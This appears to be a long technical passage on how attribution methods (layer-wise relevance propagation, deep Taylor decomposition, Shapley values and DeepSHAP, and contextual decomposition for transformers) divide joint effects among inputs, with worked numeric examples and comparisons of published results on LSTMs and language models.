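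The defining constraint of layer-wise relevance propagation is that the scores in each layer must have the same total. Many rules satisfy this constraint, including some bad ones. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs scores of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

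### Sharing a neuron's score

Let zᵢ be a neuron's weighted inputs, z their sum plus the bias b, and R the score that has reached the neuron from above. LRP takes two steps:

1. The activation function passes R back unchanged, because it has only one input, z.
2. The weighted sum shares R in proportion to the contributions, so input i gets (zᵢ/z)·R.

The activation function therefore affects how much score is shared, but not the proportions. In example A the ReLU outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to later layers and receives no score, and both sides get 0. For a ReLU with no bias, the scores always match those from DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference.

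Dividing by z causes trouble when z is close to zero. For a ReLU at the output this is harmless, since the score shrinks along with z. But a sigmoid with parts 3 and −2.99 outputs about 0.5, and dividing that by 0.01 leads to scores of about 151 and −150. Bach and colleagues had in mind functions such as ReLU and tanh, which are 0 at 0. To keep scores bounded, they also add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

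Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε·sign(z)) · R.

The constant absorbs some of the score, so the inputs' shares no longer add up exactly to R.

Their other remedy shares the score separately among positive and negative contributions. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the totals of each kind, then

Rᵢ = (p·zᵢ⁺/z⁺ + q·zᵢ⁻/z⁻)·R, with p + q = 1.

Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives credit only to positive contributions. Grégoire Montavon and colleagues later proposed a compromise, the γ rule. When z is positive, the rule multiplies each positive contribution by 1 + γ before sharing the score proportionally. The table applies these rules to a ReLU with no bias.

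| Rule | Parts 3 and −2 (output 1) | Parts 10 and −2 (output 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3, −2 | 10, −2 |
| Positive only (p = 1, q = 0) | 1, 0 | 8, 0 |
| p = 2, q = −1 | 2, −1 | 16, −8 |
| γ = 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 8.89, −0.89 |

With parts 3 and −2, the proportional rule assigns the whole joint term to the −2, and the positive-only rule assigns it to the 3. The scores in the third row happen to match half shares in the first column. In the second column, half shares would give 9 and −1, but the third row gives the −2 a score of −8, although that part lowered the output by only 2.

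The positive-only rule can also give credit to a side that lowers the output. If the complement's −2 is the sum of +3 and −5, the rule counts only the +3. This equals the group's positive contribution, so each side gets ½.

No setting seems to work best everywhere. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that p = 2 and q = −1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

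### What happens to the bias share

The bias b is part of z, so the proportional rule assigns it a fraction b/z of the output's score. For the ReLU with bias −1 and two inputs of 1, z is 1, so each input gets 1 and the bias gets −1. The three scores add up to the output, 1, but the inputs' scores alone add up to 2.

Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be divided among the inputs. Dividing it equally gives each input a score of ½, and the input scores again sum to 1. The positive-only rule gives the same scores without this step because it ignores the negative bias.

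### When LRP reduces to gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the proportional rule gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient. Suppose a neuron's score is its activation xⱼ times gⱼ, the gradient of the output with respect to xⱼ. This holds at the output, where the score is the output itself and the gradient is 1. An active ReLU has xⱼ = zⱼ, so the share it passes to input i is

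(xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼgⱼ.

Adding these shares over all the neurons that xᵢ feeds into gives xᵢ times its own gradient. An inactive ReLU passes back 0 under both methods, so the same relationship holds at every layer down to the input.

The argument holds only if every activation function is a ReLU, every weighted sum uses the proportional rule with a negligible ε, and biases keep their shares. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit the observation to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues.

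LRP then misses the same effects as the gradient. In the earlier network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs equal to 1, LRP assigns 0 to each input and the whole output to the constant 1.

The equivalence fails for other activation functions. If a tanh receives two inputs of 1, LRP assigns half of the output, 0.482, to each input. Gradient times input assigns only 0.071 to each, because the curve is almost flat at that point.

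### Gates: the source takes everything

Proportional sharing works for sums, but a gate multiplies two factors. Gradient times input would give each factor the full value of the product, so it would count example B's output of 0.35 twice.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, assign the product's entire score to the source and none to the gate. They argue that the gate already has its effect in the forward pass, where it determines how much of the source gets through and therefore how much score comes back to the product. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) similarly treats a gate as a weight that changes from word to word.

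In example B, the group gets 0.70 and the complement −0.35, as in generalised contextual decomposition, which later adopted the rule. The rule's weakness is clearest when the group supplies the whole gate and the complement the whole source, because the group then scores 0 even though the product would be 0 without it.

The rule still lets a word's score depend on its neighbours. In the 2017 heat maps for the class "very negative", "n't" had a negative score before "waste" and a positive one before "worth".

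Two years later, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared four gate rules. Applied to example B, they give:

| Rule | Gate, source | Group, complement |
|---|---|---|
| Source takes all | 0, 0.35 | 0.70, −0.35 |
| Half each | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.425, −0.075 |
| In proportion to the two values | 0.204, 0.146 | 0.379, −0.029 |
| In proportion to their absolute values | 0.204, 0.146 | 0.379, −0.029 |

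The last two rules differ when the source is negative. With a gate of 0.7 and a source of −0.69, the third rule divides by their sum, 0.01, and gives the gate 70 times the product. This cancellation comes from the rule, because the network multiplies these values and never adds them.

Arras and colleagues tested the rules on a task where the correct scores are known. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two numbers placed in a longer sequence. Each number's score should match its value, and everything else should score 0. Contextual decomposition, occlusion and gradient times input did this almost perfectly, as did source-takes-all, the only one of the four gate rules to do so. Fewer methods did well on a second task, subtraction.

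This is good evidence against rules that assign spurious credit. But a sum has no joint term between its two numbers, so it can't show how to divide an effect that depends on both jointly.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) also found that source-takes-all gave the most pertinent results on standard LSTMs. But in LSTMs redesigned to suit LRP, passing some of the score through the gates helped detect relevant events earlier. The best rule may therefore depend on what a network uses its gates for.

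### Attention: half to each factor

Each attention layer in a transformer multiplies signals twice. It first multiplies queries by keys to get attention scores, which a softmax turns into weights. It then multiplies these weights by values, the content taken from each position. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values rather than to the queries and keys. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

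*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives half of each product's score to each factor. If each factor in a single product of two sums then divides its half proportionally among its terms, the group keeps its own product and gets half of the mixed ones. This matches the half-share policy, as does Captum's equal split for DeepLIFT.

Half of the score now reaches the attention weights and has to pass through the softmax. If sᵢ is the softmax's output at position i and xᵢ is its input, the rule is

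new Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ·ΣRⱼ),

where the sum runs over all positions. This is gradient times input for that one layer. If every xᵢ is 0, nothing passes back. The softmax still outputs equal weights in that case, and Achtibat and colleagues treat them as a hidden bias that absorbs the score. The softmax rule that Kersten and colleagues used for contextual decomposition would give these weights to the group.

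The hidden bias can absorb much of the relevance score. If two positions have attention scores of 2 and 0, and the first position's attention weight receives a relevance score of 1, only 0.24 passes back. With attention scores of 10 and 0, almost nothing passes back. The word scores can therefore add up to much less than the output, although the total still matches the output if we count the biases.

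Forcing the softmax to pass everything back is worse, because a position with an attention score of 0 can then receive credit, and the next step divides by that 0. In one LLaMA 2 example, the two versions that did this produced relevance scores as large as 10¹⁵, compared with at most about 4 for AttnLRP.

For layer normalisation, both CP-LRP and AttnLRP treat the standard deviation as a constant. In the earlier example, with a group part of (0.01, −0.01) and a remaining part of (−2, 2), the group's part after normalisation is then about (0.005, −0.005), compared with (1, −1) under Kersten and colleagues' rule.

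### Tests of the two rules

Achtibat and colleagues changed the rules for one type of layer at a time, which the studies of contextual decomposition had not done. For LLaMA 2, they erased words in order of importance, first starting with the most important and then with the least, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. For Mixtral, which answered questions about a passage, they checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer.

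| Layers using AttnLRP's rules (the rest use CP-LRP's) | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| All of these and expert routing | n/a | n/a | 0.96 |

The third row is the most useful for comparing gate rules because the change to the feed-forward layers only replaces source-takes-all with halves, while the change to the attention layers also brings in the softmax rule. The feed-forward change improved all three results.

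On the language model Flan-T5, which has no gated feed-forward layers, AttnLRP's rules raised accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.94. On an image transformer, the rule for weighted sums mattered much more than the product rule. Switching the weighted-sum rule from ε to γ raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the γ rule scored 6.19.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested both rules on subject-verb agreement in real sentences. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

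| Model | Source takes all | Half each (AttnLRP) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP performs better than the other rule on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The gap may be larger on Llama because the two rules also treat its gated feed-forward layers differently. That wouldn't explain why the results differ between BERT and GPT-2, because neither model has such gates.

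*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used leave-one-out scores as the standard. On BERT, holding the attention weights constant agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP's product rule did, especially in the middle and later layers, though the product rule could be more helpful in the early ones. Across the two tests on BERT, which rule does better therefore depends on whether the target is the grammatical subject or the effect of deleting a word.

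You et al. also show that the shares assigned by halving depend on the order of multiplication. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Achtibat et al.'s rule for a single product of three factors would give each 8. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24 in every case, since setting any of them to 0 removes the whole output. You et al. found the same dependence in a small attention model without a softmax, where the two orders of multiplication produced different attributions for the same function.

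Two successors keep parts of this approach. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules for positional encoding, which gives a transformer the order of its inputs, because leaving it out breaks conservation. *HiLRP* (2026), for image transformers, splits products such as query times key evenly but applies source-takes-all to gates and softmax denominators by holding them constant.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of root

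LRP began as a set of rules that met a constraint. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offered a derivation for them. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point x̃ by a straight-line formula:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (slope for input i at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

If x̃ is a root (f(x̃) = 0), the first term disappears and each remaining term can serve as an input's score. Deep Taylor decomposition does this neuron by neuron instead of for the whole network at once, but the user still has to choose the root.

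That choice settles the allocation rule. Take the ReLU with parts 3 and −2 again. Any pair of parts that sums to 0 is a root on the edge of the active region, where the slope for each part is 1:

| Root | Scores | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3, −2 | Proportional |
| (1, −1) | 2, −1 | p = 2, q = −1 |
| (2, −2) | 1, 0 | Positive only |
| (2.5, −2.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | Nearest root |

More generally, the root (3 − a, a − 3) gives scores of a and 1 − a. Every complete split of this neuron's output corresponds to some root, so the derivation constrains λ no more than completeness did.

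Sixt and Landgraf prove a broader version of this for ReLU networks. If the roots stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. If the roots move with the input, their movement adds a term that the user can shape to produce any explanation. They conclude that the theory behind the method is clearly insufficient because it can justify anything.

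They also checked whether the usual rules satisfy the theory's condition that a root must lie in the same linear region as the input. For one rule on a small random network, only 38.7% of the roots even had the same gradient as the input.

Deep Taylor decomposition can yield different rules for gates. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* uses it to derive the source-takes-all rule by choosing the nearest root in a model of the gate. Achtibat and colleagues derive an equal split between source and gate by expanding at the actual input and dividing the leftover constant equally.

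*When Explanations Lie* reported that heat maps from the positive-only rule hardly depend on a network's later layers. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek responded in 2022 by testing the rule on a network that answered questions about pictures of simple objects. The rule highlighted the right objects, and they suggested that the problem might mainly affect very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated that set-up with a network that reached 93.5% accuracy. When they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer, the heat map looked the same as the one for the right answer, and it changed only when they changed the question. They explain that the network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so a heat map can highlight the right object without showing how those layers choose an answer.

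Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that heat maps respond to the chosen answer when the final layers use the proportional rule and the convolutional layers use the positive-only rule. They object that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

Achtibat and colleagues still use the Taylor framework, but for products they also give a derivation that needs no root point. With zero as the baseline, a product is 0 unless all its factors are present, so every factor plays the same role and the Shapley value gives each an equal share.

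## Shapley values for a whole network and for each layer

Contextual decomposition's averaging over orders, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule and AttnLRP's halving of products all split a joint term equally between two parties. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now called the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a jointly earned payoff among any number of players. In feature attribution, the players are usually the input features and the payoff is the network's output, so the method can score features without splitting any activation inside the network.

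### An equal share of every joint term

Write v(S) for the payoff when only the players in a set S take part. If player i then joins, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all the orders in which n players could join:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

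Two players can join in only two orders, so the formula reduces to half shares, which are 1 and −1 in example A and 0.425 and −0.075 in example B.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the values add up to the payoff with all players minus the payoff with none.
- Symmetry: if two players would add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
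- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of their values in those two.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, also shows how Shapley values divide joint terms. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, one for each set of players T, whose value is 1 if all of T is present and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, players outside T get nothing by the dummy axiom, and members of T get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. Additivity makes a player's Shapley value the weighted sum of its shares in these games. The weights are the separate effects and joint terms, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends, so each joint term is divided equally among the players in its set. The dividend of a pair is J, and the dividend of a larger set is the set's value minus the dividends of all the smaller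 sets inside it.

The Shapley value therefore divides each joint term equally among the features involved in it. In the study-room example of Deng and colleagues, the book gets its own 3 plus a third of the joint 2, or about 3.67, while the desk and the lamp get about 0.67 each. Leave-one-out would give the full joint 2 to each of the three objects, so the attributions would total 9, although the score is only 5.

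### Who counts as a player

An equal share depends on how many players there are to share with. Take the ReLU from the DeepLIFT section that receives +4 and −2 from the group and −3 from the complement, and outputs 0. If each number is a player, the Shapley values are 11/6, −2/3 and −7/6, so the group's two members total 7/6. If the group is a single player with a part of 2, it gets 1. (RevealCancel's 1.2 matches neither.)

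| Effect | Size | Group's share, three players | Group's share as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| +4 with −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| +4 with −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| All three together | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 0 | 7/6 | 1 |

The difference comes entirely from the three-way term. Two of its three features belong to the group, so the group gets two thirds of the term when each feature is a separate player and half when the group is a single player. A joint term between one feature on each side splits in half either way, so example B gives 0.425 whether the players are the two sides or the four separate numbers.

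Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, divide the change in each feature into many small steps and treat each step as a player. For a smooth function, the result approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink. In example A, splitting the 2 and the −3 in half changes the scores from 1 and −1 to 5/6 and −5/6. As the steps shrink further, both scores approach 0, because the total is never positive on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the ReLU outputs 0 all along it. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives both features a score of 0.

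### Applying the rule layer by layer

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so 20 features require more than a million evaluations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) for Shapley values of a model's prediction, along with several ways to approximate them. One of these, Deep SHAP, finds the Shapley values of each small component of a network, turns them into multipliers, and chains the multipliers backward as DeepLIFT does.

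At an activation function, the multiplier is the same as Rescale's. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) call this backward step "clearly an approximation", but say it is fast and preserves completeness.

A network with two ReLUs shows how much the approximation can change:

f(a, b) = ReLU(ReLU(a + b) − 1), with a = 3, b = −2 and a baseline of 0 for both.

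The output is 0. There are at least three ways to use Shapley's rule here:

- For the whole network, a alone gives ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, and the other three settings give 0. The Shapley values are 1 for a and −1 for b.
- Forward splitting applies half shares at each ReLU. The inner one turns 3 and −2 into 2 and −1. At the outer one, with the bias of −1 always present, the part from a would give 1 alone and the part from b would give 0. The joint term is −1, so the scores are ½ and −½.
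- Backward redistribution, as in Deep SHAP, starts at the outer ReLU. Its input rises by 1 from the baseline but its output doesn't change, so the multiplier is 0 and both scores are 0.

All three pairs add up to 0, as completeness requires. Forward splitting differs from the whole-network value because it has already attributed half of the cancellation to a at the inner ReLU. The outer ReLU then receives a part of 2 from a, although the network would compute 3 if a were present alone. Deep SHAP never evaluates the network with a alone, so its values don't reflect the output of 2 that a would have produced.

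Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. Example A refutes this, since DeepSHAP gives 0 and 0 there. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) correctly classify DeepSHAP as a biased estimate.

The 2019 paper also measured the error on a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with large positive and negative inputs. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. The paper also changed Deep SHAP to average the scores from many baselines instead of using a single average baseline. On a small image classifier, an all-zero baseline gave dark regions very little credit, and averaging over 1,000 random baselines removed this bias. But averaging doesn't correct the error from the layer-by-layer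 step for each baseline.

The same problem affects products, as You and colleagues' example of 2 × 3 × 4 showed for AttnLRP. Sundararajan and Najmi had already found it in Deep SHAP. For x₁x₂x₃ with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓ for the whole function. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, working layer by layer instead gives ¼ to each of them and ½ to x₃. These layer-by-layer values satisfy the axioms at each multiplication but violate symmetry for the whole function.

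*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the backward approach to chains of different models, such as a neural network that feeds a decision tree. Each model can use its own attribution method as long as that method's scores are complete. The final scores are then complete too, but they can differ from the Shapley values of the whole chain.

This approximation is unnecessary for one group and its complement, because the exact Shapley value for two players takes only four runs of the network. Two of those runs, with everything present and with everything absent, are the same for every group. But the other two need an input with some features missing, which most networks can't accept.

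### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness theorem based on three properties. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of 0. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the feature's attribution does not fall. They conclude that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

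The theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which is the rule that turns a list of present and absent features into an input the model can process. The mapping determines v(S) for every set S, so two people who use different mappings can get different attributions that both satisfy the theorem.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem also contains a mistake. They drop symmetry because they believe the other three properties imply it. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with a method that always adds the features in the same order and gives each one its marginal contribution. For x₁x₂x₃, the last feature gets 1 and the others get 0, which violates symmetry but satisfies the other three properties.

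This mistake matters for dividing joint terms because the symmetry axiom makes the shares equal. With two players, a fixed order gives the whole joint term to whichever player comes last. If the group comes last with probability p, its share λ equals p, so weighting the two orders differently can produce any λ from 0 to 1. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes this family of allocations for any number of players. All its members are complete, but only equal weights on all orders give the Shapley value.

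Even a fixed baseline and a symmetry axiom don't determine a unique attribution for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi prove uniqueness theorems for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline and for integrated gradients, using lists of axioms that differ in only one place. The Shapley list includes the axiom that if the function never decreases as a feature increases, then increasing that feature never lowers its attribution. The list for integrated gradients instead has the axiom that if the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0, their attributions are proportional to their values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the Shapley value gives 170 and 46, and integrated gradients give 180 and 36.

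### Three ways to leave a feature out

There are three common ways to calculate the output when some features are missing:

- The baseline rule replaces missing features with fixed values, such as zeros.
- The marginal rule, also called interventional, replaces them with values from other examples and averages the outputs. It ignores any relationship between the missing features and the present ones.
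- The conditional rule, also called observational, averages only over values that fit the features still present.

An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows how much depends on this choice. The model is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. I​f their correlation is 0.8 and the input is (2, 1), the output is 5 and the three rules give:

| Rule | Neither feature | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Joint term | Shapley values |
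|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3, 2 |
| Marginal | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | −3.6 | 4.2, 0 |

The conditional rule makes the joint term negative and gives x₂ an attribution of zero. This is because a high x₁ suggests a high x₂, so the predicted output from x₁ alone is 6.8, and learning that x₂ is only 1 lowers it to 5. Every row uses the same allocation rule, but the size of the joint term it divides changes.

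The conditional rule can also credit a feature that the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is y², and a second feature x equals 5 only in the rare case where y does too. In that case, knowing x reveals y, so the two features split the prediction's difference from the average equally, at about 11.25 each. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, yet the conditional rule gave them nonzero scores. Adding a little noise to the data made all ten scores identical, because no two patients then shared an exact value, so any single feature identified the patient.

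The marginal rule assigns zero attribution to features the model doesn't use, but it may run the model on impossible inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing that feature independently creates rows that break this relationship, which the model hasn't learned to handle. They also cite work in which a model discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial rows, so its SHAP explanation looked fair.

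Kumar and colleagues also found that under the conditional rule, adding a redundant feature can change every feature's share. Suppose the model is A × B, the features are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each gets ½. If C, an exact copy of B, is added, A's share rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each, which together is less than B got alone. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is not, two fairness audits of the same predictions could report different numbers depending on whether they include C.

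One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders that put causes before their effects. If B causes C, C gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues say that A and B also return to their earlier values, but that depends on how the orders are weighted. Three orders put B before C, and if these orders count equally, A still gets ⅔ and B gets ⅓.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that every method that removes features must define removal. Chen, Covert and colleagues add that the axioms always hold for the game v, even where they seem to fail for the model. They recommend the marginal rule for studying which features a model's formula uses, and the conditional rule for studying what information its predictions depend on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also argues that the choice depends on the application. For example, if a mortality model uses arm circumference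 and blood pressure but not body mass index, the conditional rule can still give body mass index a high score because it is correlated with the other two. That score would mislead someone debugging the model, but a similar result could help someone looking for a proxy for a protected attribute.

This is a good answer to the charge that Shapley values are uniquely arbitrary, but it involves admitting that the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which rule to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". Sarpong and Commey advise stating which version one has computed. This is especially useful with SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee define it by the conditional rule but then assume independent features to make it practical, which amounts to the marginal rule.

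### When equal division makes sense

Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of v more important than the allocation rule, and the table above supports them. But the allocation rule still matters when there are only two players. In example A, with the baseline fixed at 0, the group's score can be anywhere from 0 to 2 depending on the rule.

Equal shares are easiest to justify when the players in a joint effect have the same role. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide $5 among three men who were paid according to the highest score among them. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so the Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. People's most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with DeepLIFT or LIME, another attribution method. The same was true of a sickness score that depended on fever and cough. Both surveys were small, with 52 and 30 people, and tested cases where treating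 the players alike seems natural.

Kumar and colleagues object to splitting a product equally between its factors. If independent features have mean 0, the Shapley value divides their product equally whatever their sizes, so 100 and 0.01, whose product is 1, get ½ each. This isn't obviously wrong, because measuring a feature in different units can turn 100 into 1 without changing the model's predictions. The relative sizes of two features may therefore mean very little.

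*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes the proportional Shapley value, which divides each joint term in proportion to what each player earns alone. This can also cause problems, such as when the separate effects have opposite signs. In example B they are 0.30 and −0.20, which sum to only 0.10, so the group's share of the joint term is 300% and the scores become 1.05 and −0.70.

Equal division is harder to defend for a gate and its source, since the gate controls how much of the source gets through. Symmetry applies to them only because the usual baseline is 0 for both. But an LSTM's sigmoid gate never outputs 0, and it outputs ½ when it has no input. In example B, the gate is 0.7 and the source is 0.5. If an absent gate counts as ½, the source alone produces 0.25, the gate alone produces 0, and the joint term is 0.10. The Shapley value therefore gives 0.30 to the source and 0.05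 to the gate, which is most of the way from equal division to the source-takes-all rule.

The gate in SwiGLU outputs 0 when its input is 0, so equal shares are easier to justify there. This fits the improvement Achtibat and colleagues saw when they switched LLaMA 2's gated feed-forward layers from source-takes-all to equal shares, although they didn't test this explanation. Attention weights are more like the sigmoid gate because the softmax keeps them above 0.

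## Contextual decomposition in transformers: dividing attention and tracing circuits

A transformer's attention weights depend on the whole input, so a method that carries β and γ forward must divide the weights as well as the content they multiply. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules for this, called CD-T. When attention multiplies two signals, CD-T credits the group only with the product of the group's part of each signal and assigns all the mixed products to the complement.

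Earlier versions of contextual decomposition scored words or image patches. CD-T can also score parts of the network, which helps researchers find the circuit for a task, the small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on that task.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. An attention head updates the list at one position with information from the positions it can see:

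1. It computes a query from the list at the reading position, and a key and a value from the list at every visible position.
2. It multiplies the query by each key entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This gives one attention score for each position.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The weight at position i is e^(scoreᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all positions.
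4. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Joint terms can arise in the last three steps. The queries, keys and values are weighted sums, so Hsu and colleagues split them with the proportional bias rule from image networks. For the other steps, the rules are

β score = β query · β key / √d

β weights = softmax(β scores)

β output = sum of β weight × β value.

In each case γ is the actual result minus β. The two product rules match the rule at an LSTM's input gate. Kersten and colleagues had used the same softmax rule for the SHA-RNN.

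### Attention that the group did not cause

Suppose a text has two tokens, the group is the first token, and a head in the first layer attends from the second token. Both tokens have a value of 2. The first token's key helps determine its attention score, but the query comes entirely from the second token, so CD-T assigns both attention scores to the complement. The group's scores are therefore both 0, and the softmax turns them into weights of ½ each.

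The group's value is 2 at the first token and 0 at the second, so its share of the output is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. It gets this share wherever the head actually attends:

| Actual weights (first token, second token) | CD-T: group, complement | Each value times its actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 1.8 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1.8, 0.2 |

Both columns of scores add up to the output of 2. In the first row, CD-T credits the group with five times as much content as the head took from it, and in the second row with little more than half of what the head took.

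This usually happens in the first layer. Whenever the reading position is outside the group, the group contributes nothing to the query, so its scores are 0 everywhere and its weights are equal. With 100 visible tokens, a one-token group keeps 1% of its value, even if the head puts almost all its attention on that token.

The ½ resembles the bias of an LSTM gate, which also lets some of the group's content through regardless of the other words. Moving the ½ to the complement would cause a worse problem, because the group's weights would all be 0. The last rule requires the group's part of both factors, so none of the group's content could reach another position through that layer. Fixing the softmax rule would therefore also require changing the rule for weights and values.

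### Layer normalisation and the feed-forward layers

Hsu and colleagues say self-attention was the only transformer module that still lacked a decomposition rule. They give no rule for layer normalisation or the feed-forward activation function, and refer readers to the papers on LSTMs and image networks for other modules. Those papers cover sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, but GPT-2, the main model in the new tests, uses layer normalisation and GELU.

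The obvious candidate for GELU is β′ = GELU(β), because GELU(0) is 0. Layer normalisation is harder, because the rules used by Kersten and colleagues and by AttnLRP can give a tiny group part very different scores. The published equations therefore don't fully determine a score in GPT-2, and readers have to check the code to see which rule produced it.

Applying CD-T to newer models requires further approximations. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reimplements CD-T for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models. Many of these use gated feed-forward layers and rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The toolkit's CD-T documentation describes its handling of both as "documented approximations".

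### What β means when the group is an attention head

When the group consists of words, β starts as the input from those words and γ as the input from all the other words. The output of a head inside the network has no such natural split, because it already mixes information from many words. Hsu and colleagues therefore set γ to the head's average output over a set of comparison prompts, and β to the head's deviation from that average. If one entry of the output is 5 on the current prompt and 4 on average, β is 1 and γ is 4 for that entry.

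β then measures what is unusual about a head's output on this prompt. A head that outputs the same large values on every prompt has a β of 0, even if the model would perform badly without it. The comparison prompts also determine the baseline. For a task about names, the comparison sentences contain random names, so γ contains the part of the output due to sentence structure and β contains the part that depends on the particular names in the prompt.

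The split imitates mean ablation, a standard experiment that replaces a head's output with its average and reruns the network. But mean ablation credits β with all the joint terms, as leave-one-out does, while CD-T starts from the same β and then assigns the mixed products to γ.

### Recovering circuits that people had found by hand

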